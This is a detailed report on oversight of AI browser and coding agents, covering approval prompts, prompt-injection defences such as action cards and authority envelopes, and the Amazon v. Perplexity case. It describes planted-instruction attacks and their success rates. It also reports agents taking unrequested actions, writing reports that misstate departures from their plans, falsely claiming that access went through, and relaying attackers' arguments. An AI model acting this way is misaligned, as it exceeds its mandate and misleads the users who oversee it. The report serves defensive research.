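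A website can also mislead an agent without hidden instructions, through designs that researchers call dark patterns. A shop might pre-tick a box for personalised advertising or add an item to the cart without asking. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether people avoid these designs better when they do a task themselves or when they supervise an agent.

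Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on another eight, all on mock websites with fictional personal details. For the supervised tasks, they watched a recording of Operator, which they could pause. Letting it play counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as disagreeing with an action. The set-up resembles Watch Mode more than a confirmation, because the agent continues unless the person steps in.

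People avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising an agent, by a simple average across 16 kinds of dark pattern. Tang and colleagues' table shows that people did better when supervising in ten of the 16 tasks, equally well at 100% in four and worse in two, although the paper says supervision helped in 14. The biggest gain was with harmful default settings, which 33.3% of people avoided when working alone and 80.0% when supervising. Each task's percentages are based on only about 11 people each, so one person's choice moves a percentage by about nine points.

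It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the supervisors. Operator may have avoided some manipulations by itself, and the experiment had no matching group in which it worked unsupervised. Participants often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected. This counted as avoiding the manipulation, but a real user would still need to finish the task.

Supervisors tended to look only where the agent was looking. One participant hadn't seen the other products on a page because the agent had already clicked on one. But people almost always examined an action when the agent asked for confirmation, for instance before placing an order. This suggests that asking for confirmation is more reliable than having people simply watch. However, checking an order carefully won't reveal that there was a better product further down the page.

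### People can feel sure and still miss the error

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, a research system with a live browser agent. It lets people edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. The participants did three set tasks at once: adding a pizza to a cart, collecting recipes, and comparing the price of an aquarium's annual passes with daily tickets.

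Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical trouble, the person and the agent together got 16 wrong. One participant asked for garlic puffs and fries as well as the pizza. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

The researchers later built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with another 12 people, it helped them find errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster. Accuracy hardly changed (0.18 standard deviations), and when people missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right (0.85). Twelve people are too few for precise estimates, but greater confidence with little change in accuracy is worrying because a user who feels sure has less reason to check the cart.

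Programmers have a similar problem. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. Its code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a test fail, and sometimes had a defect that the available tests didn't catch. Participants readily identified faulty code when they saw a failure, but they often missed the defects that the tests didn't catch, while remaining highly confident. An agent's mistaken purchase usually resembles one of these missed defects, because the shop accepts an order for the wrong coffee without showing an error.

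### What 290 reports about damaged files show

Laboratory tasks can't show which failures people run into in everyday use. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files on people's own computers between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users report software problems, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. In 158 of the reports, the harm had already happened. The others described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses not yet shown to cause damage.

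Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, where the user had let the agent run without asking, and 31 involved an uninformative prompt. A few involved both. An example of an uninformative prompt is a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but, if approved, lets the agent run whatever code is in that script. Problems with user review were rarely the only cause, since failures in the agent's own software contributed to 218 reports and mistakes by the model to 168.

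These counts don't give failure rates, because people write reports when something goes wrong and nobody counted the sessions that went well. The 80 reports that involve automatic approval are 28% of the total. If 28% of all sessions used automatic approval, it could account for that share of reports without adding any risk. If only 5% did, the same 80 reports would suggest that automatic approval is much more dangerous than asking the user first.

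Files on a computer also differ from web accounts because software on the user's machine can keep a copy of a file and restore it, while an order or a message goes to a server that the user doesn't control. However, most people find it easier to judge a $27 coffee order than a line of code. The lesson about uninformative prompts applies best to browser actions, because neither "Allow place_order?" nor `python3 setup.py` shows the user what the action will do.

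### Why a high approval rate is hard to interpret

A company that runs an agent can easily count how often its users click "Approve", but the count alone reveals little about their attention. Suppose that a share *b* of the requests is harmful, and that users approve a share *s* of the safe requests and a share *u* of the harmful ones. Then:

approval rate = (1 − *b*)*s* + *bu*

Hossain's volunteers who saw only a short description approved 91.7% of the safe requests and 55.0% of the unsafe ones. Half of the requests were unsafe, so they approved 73% overall. If only one request in 100 had been unsafe and they had judged each kind the same way, they would have approved 91% overall without paying any less attention.

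When harmful requests are this rare, approving all of them barely raises the overall approval rate. A rate above 90% could therefore come from careful users with a well-behaved agent, from users who approve requests without reading them, or from a mixture of the two.

A company could separate these explanations by planting requests that users ought to refuse. For example, after a user asks for two bags of coffee, the agent would occasionally request approval to buy twenty, and the software would cancel that order whatever the user clicked. The company would compare how often users approved the planted requests with how often they approved similar correct ones. If users approved both at nearly the same rate, they probably weren't reading. If they approved almost all the correct requests and refused the planted ones, the high approval rate would mostly reflect good requests.

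The planted requests would have to be rare, because frequent ones would make users more alert than usual. Users should also agree to the testing beforehand. One request per person could be enough. If 300 users each received one and 30 approved it, the company could estimate the true approval rate at between about 7% and 14%. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also treats the quality of oversight as something organisations can measure from people's behaviour.

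Response times can't replace such a test. In Hossain's study, people spent longer on the log than on the ledger, but approved more of the unsafe requests when using the log.

### Asking about every action or only some

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared asking users about every action with asking selectively. In the study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were needed for the user's requests and the agent added the other seven unprompted, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. No attacker was involved, and the agent had no access to real accounts.

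One group approved or refused every action. For another, a model had reviewed the actions in advance and passed only some of them to the user. The last group set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Asked about every action | Asked when a model flagged the action | Asked according to the user's own rules |
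|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 on average |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, along with three legitimate ones, so a person had approved every unrequested action that went ahead in that group. Cutting the requests from 18 to 10 reduced the time people spent on them by only 16%, because they took about 12 seconds per request instead of 8. The small difference in the table in how many unrequested actions people blocked could easily be chance.

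Habituation builds up over days and weeks, but Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes. That could explain why the result seems to conflict with evidence from phones and browsers that people stop paying attention when software prompts them too often. Prompting less often may have benefits that such a short study can't detect.

The rules did worse than Yan expected, mostly because people used them to put off decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. That rate is high partly because people who chose "never" had already blocked some unrequested actions. But even counting those blocks, the group's blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who judged every action. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the participants.

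Some approvals in this study were not mistakes. Most people in all three groups let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't requested but might well appreciate. The lounge pass is a clearer test because it cost money. People approved it in 32% of cases when they judged every action, 39% when the model flagged it and 61% under their own rules.

### Checking partway through a long task

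In a task with many steps, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checking only at the end with checking at a few points along the way. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking video game. The agent made ordinary mistakes in six of each person's seven trials.

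The researchers wrote a program to choose which steps the user should check. Starting from the last step the user has verified, it tries each later step as the next check and adds the time the user would need to look at the result to the expected time to finish from there. If the result might be wrong, the total also includes the time to find the first mistake and redo the work from that point, weighted by the chance that the first mistake is at each step. The program works backwards from the end of the task and picks the checks with the shortest expected total time.

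The benefit of stopping to check halfway depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. In the shopping task, the agent had an 87.5% chance of getting each of the eight steps right, so it would complete them all correctly only 34% of the time (0.875⁸). At 99% per step, it would do so 92% of the time, and a halfway check would save much less.

Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks along the way, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took with a single check at the end. Almost all of this benefit came from tasks with early mistakes, which the checks shortened by about 29%. The checks made little difference when the mistake came in the middle, and made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. Each check also took 38% less time than the average check at the end, since people had fewer steps to review. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred to check along the way.

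Zhou and colleagues didn't have people in the main study approve every step, so their results don't show how that would compare. In earlier interviews, one person said they would rather do a task themselves than check each of the agent's steps. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adjusted how closely they supervised according to risk, task complexity, their trust in the agent and available time.

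The method minimises time and assumes that the agent can redo whatever went wrong. That assumption holds for a shopping cart, which the user can correct until checkout, but not for a payment. For the coffee order, checking the cart partway through might save time, but the user would still need to approve the purchase before it happens.

### Approving a plan or reviewing afterwards

Approving a plan takes only one interruption, but there is less evidence about how well it works. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong input at a later step. For example, a person might approve the plan "Order the cheapest decaf", and the agent might then enter a quantity of twenty instead of two. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier research by He and colleagues, which found that involving users in planning did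 not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' own study, participants could edit the plan and still got over half of the attempts wrong, although the study had no comparison group without a plan.

An agent can also depart from its plan without making this clear afterwards. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares what coding agents planned, did and reported. Their final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report shifted back towards the plan. Someone who approves a plan and later reads the agent's summary could therefore find that the two match, even though the agent did something else. A software log kept independently of the agent, or the shop's own order page, is a better basis for review.

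Reviewing an agent's changes afterwards works best if the changes are not yet final. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. They gave the agent 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still have rejected the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agent needed an average of 0.4 approvals per task, compared with 0.9 without the system. A program answered the approval requests in place of a user, so these figures measure interruptions, not how well people judge the changes.

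Websites could similarly delay some actions. A shop could wait an hour before charging for an agent's order, and a mail service could hold an agent's messages before sending them. The user could then review several actions together and cancel any that were wrong. A bank transfer that goes through immediately can't be cancelled this way, so the user has to check the amount and recipient before the agent sends it.

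## Two designs that tie approval to the action carried out

Checking the amount and recipient of a bank transfer protects the user only if the confirmation prompt describes the transfer accurately and the browser then sends that transfer. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) points out that these prompts often take their wording from the web page's labels or the model's own summary. An attacker who can write on the page can influence both, so a user may approve one action while the agent carries out another.

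An approval can also fail to match the action the agent then takes. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the approval never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed, such as a script that someone rewrote after the user approved it.

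Two designs from autumn 2026 address this. The Verifiable Action Card, published in September, works in the browser and improves what the user sees before approving. The authority envelope, which Hossen published in October, works at the website that receives the request and doesn't ask the user anything when the request arrives.

### A prompt built from the form

When the agent is about to submit something, a program inspects the button and the form around it, and builds the card from what it finds there. The card can show:

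- the kind of action, such as a transfer
- the domain that will receive the data
- the recipient
- the amount
- any file the agent would upload
- the button's own label

If a button has a harmless label but its form would send $5,000 to a stranger, the card shows a transfer, the amount and the stranger's address, none of which the agent's model writes.

The program also compares the recipient and amount with the user's request. It marks the action as high-risk if the request doesn't mention them, or if the user asked only for information and the agent is about to submit something. Otherwise the user gets a lighter, one-tap prompt. The program applies fixed rules to the form to decide when to ask, whereas WebMCP's `consequentialHint` relies on the website to mark its own tools.

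The browser shows the card in its own interface, where the web page can't cover or restyle it, and the most prominent button is "Deny".

When the user approves the card, the software records what they approved and compares it with the request about to leave the browser. If the recipient or amount has changed, beyond differences in spacing or capital letters, the software stops the request and shows the card again. Irshad and colleagues describe this comparison in two ways, one covering only the recipient and amount and the other also covering the kind of action and the destination. The second is safer because the first could let the same amount go to a different website.

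Even an accurate card describes only what the browser sends, so it wouldn't show a subscription that a shop's server adds to a coffee order.

### Zero successful attacks, but a simulated user

Irshad and colleagues built a working browser with the card and tested it on 24 scenarios (13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks), using web pages on their own server. They ran the scenarios with five models and counted 293 trials.

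| What happened before the action ran | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 78% | 80% |
| A confirmation based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| The Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

The ordinary confirmation hardly helped, because the label usually looked harmless. The card stopped every attack and didn't wrongly block any legitimate tasks. Agents failed about a fifth of the legitimate tasks whether or not they had to ask for approval.

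However, the test used a program in place of a human user. The program refused every action that the card marked as high-risk. With the ordinary confirmation, it refused only if the label contained an alarming word, such as "delete", that wasn't in the user's request. Irshad and colleagues attribute the whole gap between 72% and 0% to what each prompt displayed, but this difference in rules could explain some of it.

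The zero therefore means that the software flagged or stopped every harmful action the agents attempted. Real users would approve some of the flagged actions. Hossain's volunteers approved 24% of unsafe requests even with the most helpful prompt. In the card's trials, agents attempted the harmful action in 76% of attacks. If users approved 24% of those actions, about 18% of attacks would succeed. This is a rough estimate from two very different experiments, but 18% would still be a large improvement on 72%.

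Two scenarios targeted the card itself. In one, the page changed the recipient after the user approved, and in the other, the recipient resembled someone the user had named. The card stopped both, but Irshad and colleagues leave systematic testing against changing pages to later work.

### An envelope fixed before the agent starts

Hossen moved the check to the service that receives the approval, because agents will press the approval button on a consent page themselves. Before the agent opens any page, software works out from the user's task who may receive access and gives the result, called the authority envelope, to the service.

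Hossen tested it on two kinds of authorisation. A consent grant lets another company's app use the user's account, so the envelope specifies the app and the account. A webhook registration makes a service send the account's events, such as billing records, to a particular web address from then on, so the envelope specifies the address. Both stay in effect after the agent finishes, so one wrong click can expose data for months.

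The service checks each request against the envelope without involving a person or a model. The app and account must both match, and a web address must match character for character. Text on a web page can change what the agent requests but not what the envelope permits. If the user asked only for a summary, the envelope is empty, so the service rejects every request for access.

### Seventy attacks sent, seventy rejected

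The experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 on test websites that Hossen ran. In the attack runs, text on a page misled the agent into seeking access that the user hadn't mentioned in the task. In the control runs, the user named the app and account, or the web address, in the task.

| Test | Runs in which the service granted access |
|---|---|
| Attack with no defence | 73 of 73 |
| Attack with an instruction to the model | 7 of 10 |
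| Attack with the service's check | 0 of 70 |
| Control with the service's check | 73 of 73 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed that only the user's task could authorise access. With this instruction, seven attacks still succeeded and one in ten legitimate tasks failed. On another version of the pages, which had clues such as markings that identified the planted text as untrusted, only one attack in ten succeeded with the same instruction. A developer who tested only on those pages would have greatly overestimated the protection.

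The service's check did not make the agents harder to deceive. They sent the unauthorised request in all 70 runs, and some tried again after a rejection, for a total of 103 requests. In another test, the user's task named one account, but the consent page requested access to a different one. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong account in all five runs, and the service rejected each approval. GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch and sent no approval in any of its eight runs.

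The agent can still pass the attack on to the user. In 49 of the 53 runs in which the service rejected a consent grant, the agent's final answer listed approving the access as a next step. In two others, it wrongly reported that the access had gone through. A user who trusts such an answer could press the button that the service had kept the agent from using. The service should therefore tell the user directly what it rejected and why.

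Each combination of model, page and defence had only 5 to 10 runs, and every attack run of the same kind used the same planted text. The 70 rejections are repetitions of a few tests, so they are weak evidence about other attacks. The result for the instruction is also imprecise, since 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from 35% to 93%.

The sample size matters less for the rejections, because an empty envelope matches nothing and the service would have rejected the requests however many runs there were. Working out the envelope is harder. Hossen's program recognised only the task wordings used in the control runs and produced an empty envelope for everything else. A program that reads ordinary requests will make mistakes, and each one will either block access the user wanted or permit access they didn't.

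### Related tests of checks at the service

In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) tested the same principle on more kinds of action, involving files, calendars, email and payments. The experiment recorded what an agent asked to do after reading a planted instruction, then submitted the same request under different credentials. With broad credentials, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the agents' decisions led to a harmful action, depending on which of five small models made them. With credentials limited to the task, none did, and the service blocked no permitted request. Here too, Hagverdiyev had supplied each task's limits in advance.

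In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to derive the limits automatically. In their design, each service receives the user's task and uses a language model to translate it into the exact call it should expect. The service then checks each incoming call against the expected one with a fixed comparison. Suppose the user asks to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from a Chase account. Citi signs the balance it reports, so if the balance is $400, Chase can verify that the payment should be exactly $100.

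This system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks in its test and blocked all 634 altered calls. But Sharma and colleagues assume that the user's task is unambiguous, and every service would need a language model that translates it correctly. The system would also reveal the task to the services, which some users may not want.

### Connecting the wrong calendar app

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Connect Maple Calendar to my work account." The agent follows a setup guide and reaches a genuine consent page, but the app requesting access is Northstar Sync.

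The Verifiable Action Card would interrupt the agent before it pressed "Approve access", but the facts on the card don't include an app's name. The name may not be in the form either, since in Hossen's test the service's server kept the names of the app and account. The card could therefore correctly show that the agent was about to submit a form to the user's account provider, without showing that Northstar would get the access. It also might not mark the request as high-risk, because there would be no recipient or amount to compare.

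Adding fields for the app, the account and the type of access would fix the display if the browser could get those facts from a source the page's author can't alter. The card could then show "Give Northstar Sync access to your work account", with a warning that the user hadn't mentioned Northstar.

The envelope would contain Maple Calendar and the work account, so the service would reject Northstar without asking the user. It would also reject Maple if the agent tried to connect it to the user's personal account.

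| Request that arrives | Card as published | Card with the extra fields | Envelope as tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple, work account | Asks, but may not name the app | Asks and names Maple | Allows it |
| Northstar, work account | Asks, but may not name the app | Asks and warns about Northstar | Rejects it |
| Maple, personal account | Asks, but may not name the account | Asks and warns about the account | Rejects it |
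| Maple, work account, with access to email as well | Asks, but may not mention email | Asks and mentions email | Allows it |

The last row shows a gap in the envelope. Hossen's service checked that the type of access matched the app's pending request, but not that it matched the user's task. A calendar app that also asked to read the user's email would pass this check. Hossen accepts that an envelope in real use would have to specify the type of access too.

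### What each design has to trust

The card depends on the browser, the program that reads the form, and a user who pays attention, but it doesn't require trust in the model or the page. A browser maker could introduce it alone, since websites don't have to change anything. However, its rules are written for forms and submit buttons, and would need to be extended to cover site tools that run as scripts.

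The envelope doesn't depend on the user's attention when the request arrives, but websites would have to do much more. A service has to recognise when an agent is controlling the session, or it might apply an empty envelope to the account holder's own clicks. This is difficult when the agent sends the same cookie as the user. The service also has to receive the envelope through a channel that page text can't influence, and check every route by which an agent could grant the same access.

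A company that runs agents on its own internal applications could adopt the envelope most easily, because it controls both the agents and the applications. Some checks could also take place outside the service. A webhook request contains the full web address, so the browser could compare that address with the envelope before sending the request. For a consent grant, however, the app requesting access may be identifiable only within the service.

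Services would also need a common format for envelopes. *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026) proposes a machine-readable format, but it is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard.

W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft web standard for payments, comes close to combining the two designs. It has the browser show the payment details in a way that a malicious page can't bypass. The user then confirms with the device's authentication, which signs the details, and the bank verifies the signature before authorising the payment. The bank therefore knows what the user saw as well as what the merchant is asking for.

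AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* applies a similar idea to agents' purchases. A user who is present signs the exact checkout, while one who will be away signs limits within which the agent can approve a checkout. The merchant must verify the purchase against whichever the user signed, using ordinary code rather than a language model. Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association whose payments working group will develop it further.

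### Vague tasks

If the user says only "Finish setting up my calendar", the envelope is empty, and the service rejects Maple as well as Northstar until the user names the app. Hossen accepts this inconvenience because otherwise text on a page could determine who gets access. The experiment doesn't show how often real users would have to restate their requests.

The user may not know which app to name at the start. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that the authority an agent needs can change as a task reveals new steps. The agent also might not ask for the missing detail. In *AM-Bench*'s (2026) tests, when the limits of a task were unclear, agents rarely asked for clarification and were worse at keeping to those limits. *AM-Bench* recommends telling an agent before it starts what it may access and which changes need approval.

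The card works better for vague requests, because it can show an unexpected recipient and let the user decide. But the decision then depends on the user's judgement, and a vague request gives them less to compare the card with.

A service could also reject anything outside the envelope and then ask the user whether to permit it. Sharma and colleagues' system does this when a call doesn't match the task. The question should come from the service or the browser and name the app, the account and the access requested. If the agent asked instead, it could repeat the attacker's argument, as most of the final answers did in Hossen's experiment.

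### Users who change their mind

The card appears immediately before the action, so a user who has changed their mind can refuse. The envelope is created earlier. If the user says halfway through the task, "Don't connect anything after all", the service could still accept Maple's request unless something withdraws the envelope. If the user switches to Northstar, the service will reject Northstar's request without a new envelope. Hossen didn't test either case.

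Santos-Grueiro's design handles withdrawn approvals by having the service check, at the moment it makes a change, that the approval is still valid. In one test, coding agents tried to publish software after the owner had withdrawn permission. A service that checked only whether the files had changed published all 12 updates from three of the models. With the new check, it published none. In a related test, telling the agents about the withdrawal in time also prevented nearly all unauthorised changes by those three models, but it worked less well for two others.

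In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research designs and found that most did not let users revise their permissions, although commercial agents do. Approvals that nobody withdraws can still expire. AP2 recommends that limits signed in advance expire as soon as the agent could reasonably have finished the task.

Neither the card nor the envelope withdraws access that a service has already granted. If Northstar gets access to the work account, the user has to remove it from the account's list of connected apps. By then, Northstar may already have copied the calendar.

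## Whether a user's permission suffices in Amazon v. Perplexity

Under Hossen's design, a service rejects requests that fall outside the user's own task. Amazon has gone further and refused an agent that its customers had chosen to use. The Assistant in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. In August 2026, a US appeals court sided with Perplexity without deciding whether the customer's permission is enough.

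### What a Comet user permits

Comet runs on the user's own computer, and its Assistant is optional. According to the appeals court, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser view, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating Amazon. The browser then carries out those instructions in the customer's signed-in session.

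A user who lets the Assistant shop on Amazon therefore permits it to act in the account and to send pictures of the account to Perplexity. Perplexity said that users' credentials stay on their devices and never reach its servers, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). That protects the password, but a screenshot of a checkout page can still include a home address.

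Perplexity also argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, as Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports. But customers can pass on only the rights they have, and Amazon says its terms of service don't allow an agent to use an account without identifying itself.

### Why identification matters so much

Software that requests a web page usually sends a label called a user-agent string. Perplexity could have used this string to tell Amazon that a customer had activated the Assistant, but decided not to. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), this decision was at the core of the dispute, because Amazon said the string would have let it block the Assistant. By not identifying the Assistant, Perplexity in effect let the customer, rather than Amazon, decide whether it could use the site.

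Amazon had reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents about a year before the lawsuit. Perplexity agreed, then started again with Comet, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Amazon's complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon set up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter dated 31 October, told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store, stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome and identify the agents openly.

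### Choice, security and advertising

Perplexity argues that users may choose to use the Assistant, and Amazon replies that businesses may also choose whether to allow it. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery and travel apps, which identify themselves to the businesses they buy from. Perplexity compares the Assistant to a browser feature that fills in a saved address. Neither comparison fits well, because a delivery app doesn't operate the customer's own account from the customer's own computer, and autofill doesn't find the product or send screenshots to another company.

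Amazon's complaint refers to Comet's "well-documented security vulnerabilities", as quoted in JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking*. The worry is reasonable, since Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Comet was among the agents that read content from other origins embedded in a page. However, the appeals court considered Amazon's evidence of this kind of harm limited.

Perplexity says Amazon's real concern is that agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon's advertising revenue was more than $68 billion in 2025, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*. Amazon also has its own shopping agents. It complains that Comet worsens shopping by interfering with personalised recommendations, but those recommendations also help Amazon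 sell products. Amazon does seem to follow its own disclosure rule, since its Buy for Me agent identifies itself to other brands' websites and lets them opt out.

These commercial motives are a reason to be wary of Amazon's claims about what is good for its customers, but the security problem is real regardless.

### The March injunction put Amazon's refusal first

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Amazon also sued under a similar California law.

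Suppose a customer tells an agent to order coffee through their account at a store that forbids agents. Unless the customer's permission is enough without the store's, the agent's maker may be breaking a law that also carries criminal penalties.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California found that Amazon was likely to win. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), her reason was that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, regardless of what its customers had permitted. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 appeals court decision about a company that entered Facebook accounts with the users' consent. The appeals court held that this consent was no longer enough once Facebook had told the company to stop.

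Chesney therefore issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to Mondaq, the injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the data the agents had obtained there. But the order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

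Many outside groups weighed in on the appeal. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla joined, supported Perplexity, while News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' group, supported Amazon.

### The Ninth Circuit asked who enters the account

On 4 August 2026, three judges cancelled the injunction. They first considered whether Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers at all, and took "accessed" to mean "entered".

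Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. Perplexity does not enter Amazon's computers directly, because its servers communicate with the Assistant, and only the browser on the customer's computer exchanges data with Amazon's servers. The judges also rejected the argument that Perplexity enters by using the Assistant as its tool. In their view, the customer enters with the Assistant's help. The Assistant can't be the one who enters, because the CFAA applies to people and companies, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person".

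The judges were also concerned that if Perplexity were entering Amazon's computers illegally, the customers who asked it to shop for them might have committed a crime by helping. Because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a civil one, courts resolve real ambiguities in it against liability.

Amazon's claim under the California law failed for the same reason. The judges added that an injunction would harm consumer choice. They also thought that customers unhappy with shopping through the Assistant would blame the Assistant, because they had chosen to use it.

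The finding about who uses the tool is more debatable than the finding about direct communication. The customer chooses the goal, but Perplexity's servers work out how to navigate the site. Amazon argued that this made the Assistant's actions Perplexity's. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that a provider that does enough to help its users becomes legally responsible itself, though the point at which this happens is undefined. A prompt injection could test where that point is. If a planted review makes the Assistant buy a gift card the customer never asked for, it's harder to describe the purchase as the customer's own act.

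### What the ruling left undecided

The Ninth Circuit left open whether a customer's permission outweighs a website's refusal. It thought Perplexity probably wasn't accessing Amazon's computers, so it didn't need to decide whose authorisation Perplexity required. It distinguished *Power Ventures* from this case without overturning it, so a company that enters a website's computers itself may still need the website's permission.

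That could matter for agents that don't run on the customer's computer. OpenAI's cloud browser and the remote browser that Gemini Spark can use connect to websites from remote machines. A court might still conclude that the customer is the one accessing the website, but it couldn't rely on the same reasoning about direct communication. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that make agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use.

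The judges limited their holding to "access" under the CFAA, as applied to the Assistant on Amazon.com and the evidence before them. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for interfering with Amazon's property or contracts. They added in a footnote, which Goldman quotes in the comments published with McCarthy's article, that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

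### The case since August

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges and relied more on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (21 September 2026).

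Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the amended lawsuit. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's employees might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). Such a claim would fit the August ruling because an employee is a person other than the customer.

In the latest decision, issued on or before 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). This means only that Amazon may try to prove those claims.

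### Amazon can still block an agent

The Ninth Circuit lifted an order against Perplexity but did not require Amazon to let agents in, and on 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant that Meta had launched 12 days earlier. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's Conditions of Use.

Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them, and it declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse.

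Muse prompts the user to confirm purchases, and a separate monitoring agent must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. These safeguards can assure the user that an order is correct, but they don't give Amazon any say in whether an agent places it.

Websites usually use a public file, robots.txt, to tell automated visitors which pages to stay out of, though software can ignore it. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* counted 100 entries in Amazon's file that each tell a visitor to stay out of the entire site. None applied to Muse, because Meta had not published a user-agent string for it.

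Amazon evidently recognised Muse some other way. Recognising an agent is harder when it uses an ordinary browser, and a website that mistakes a real customer for an agent could lock them out. The block on Comet in 2025 suggests a block may not last long if the agent's maker is determined to get around it. Shopify, by contrast, confirmed that Muse would be able to complete purchases on its platform.

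### Who can switch the agent off

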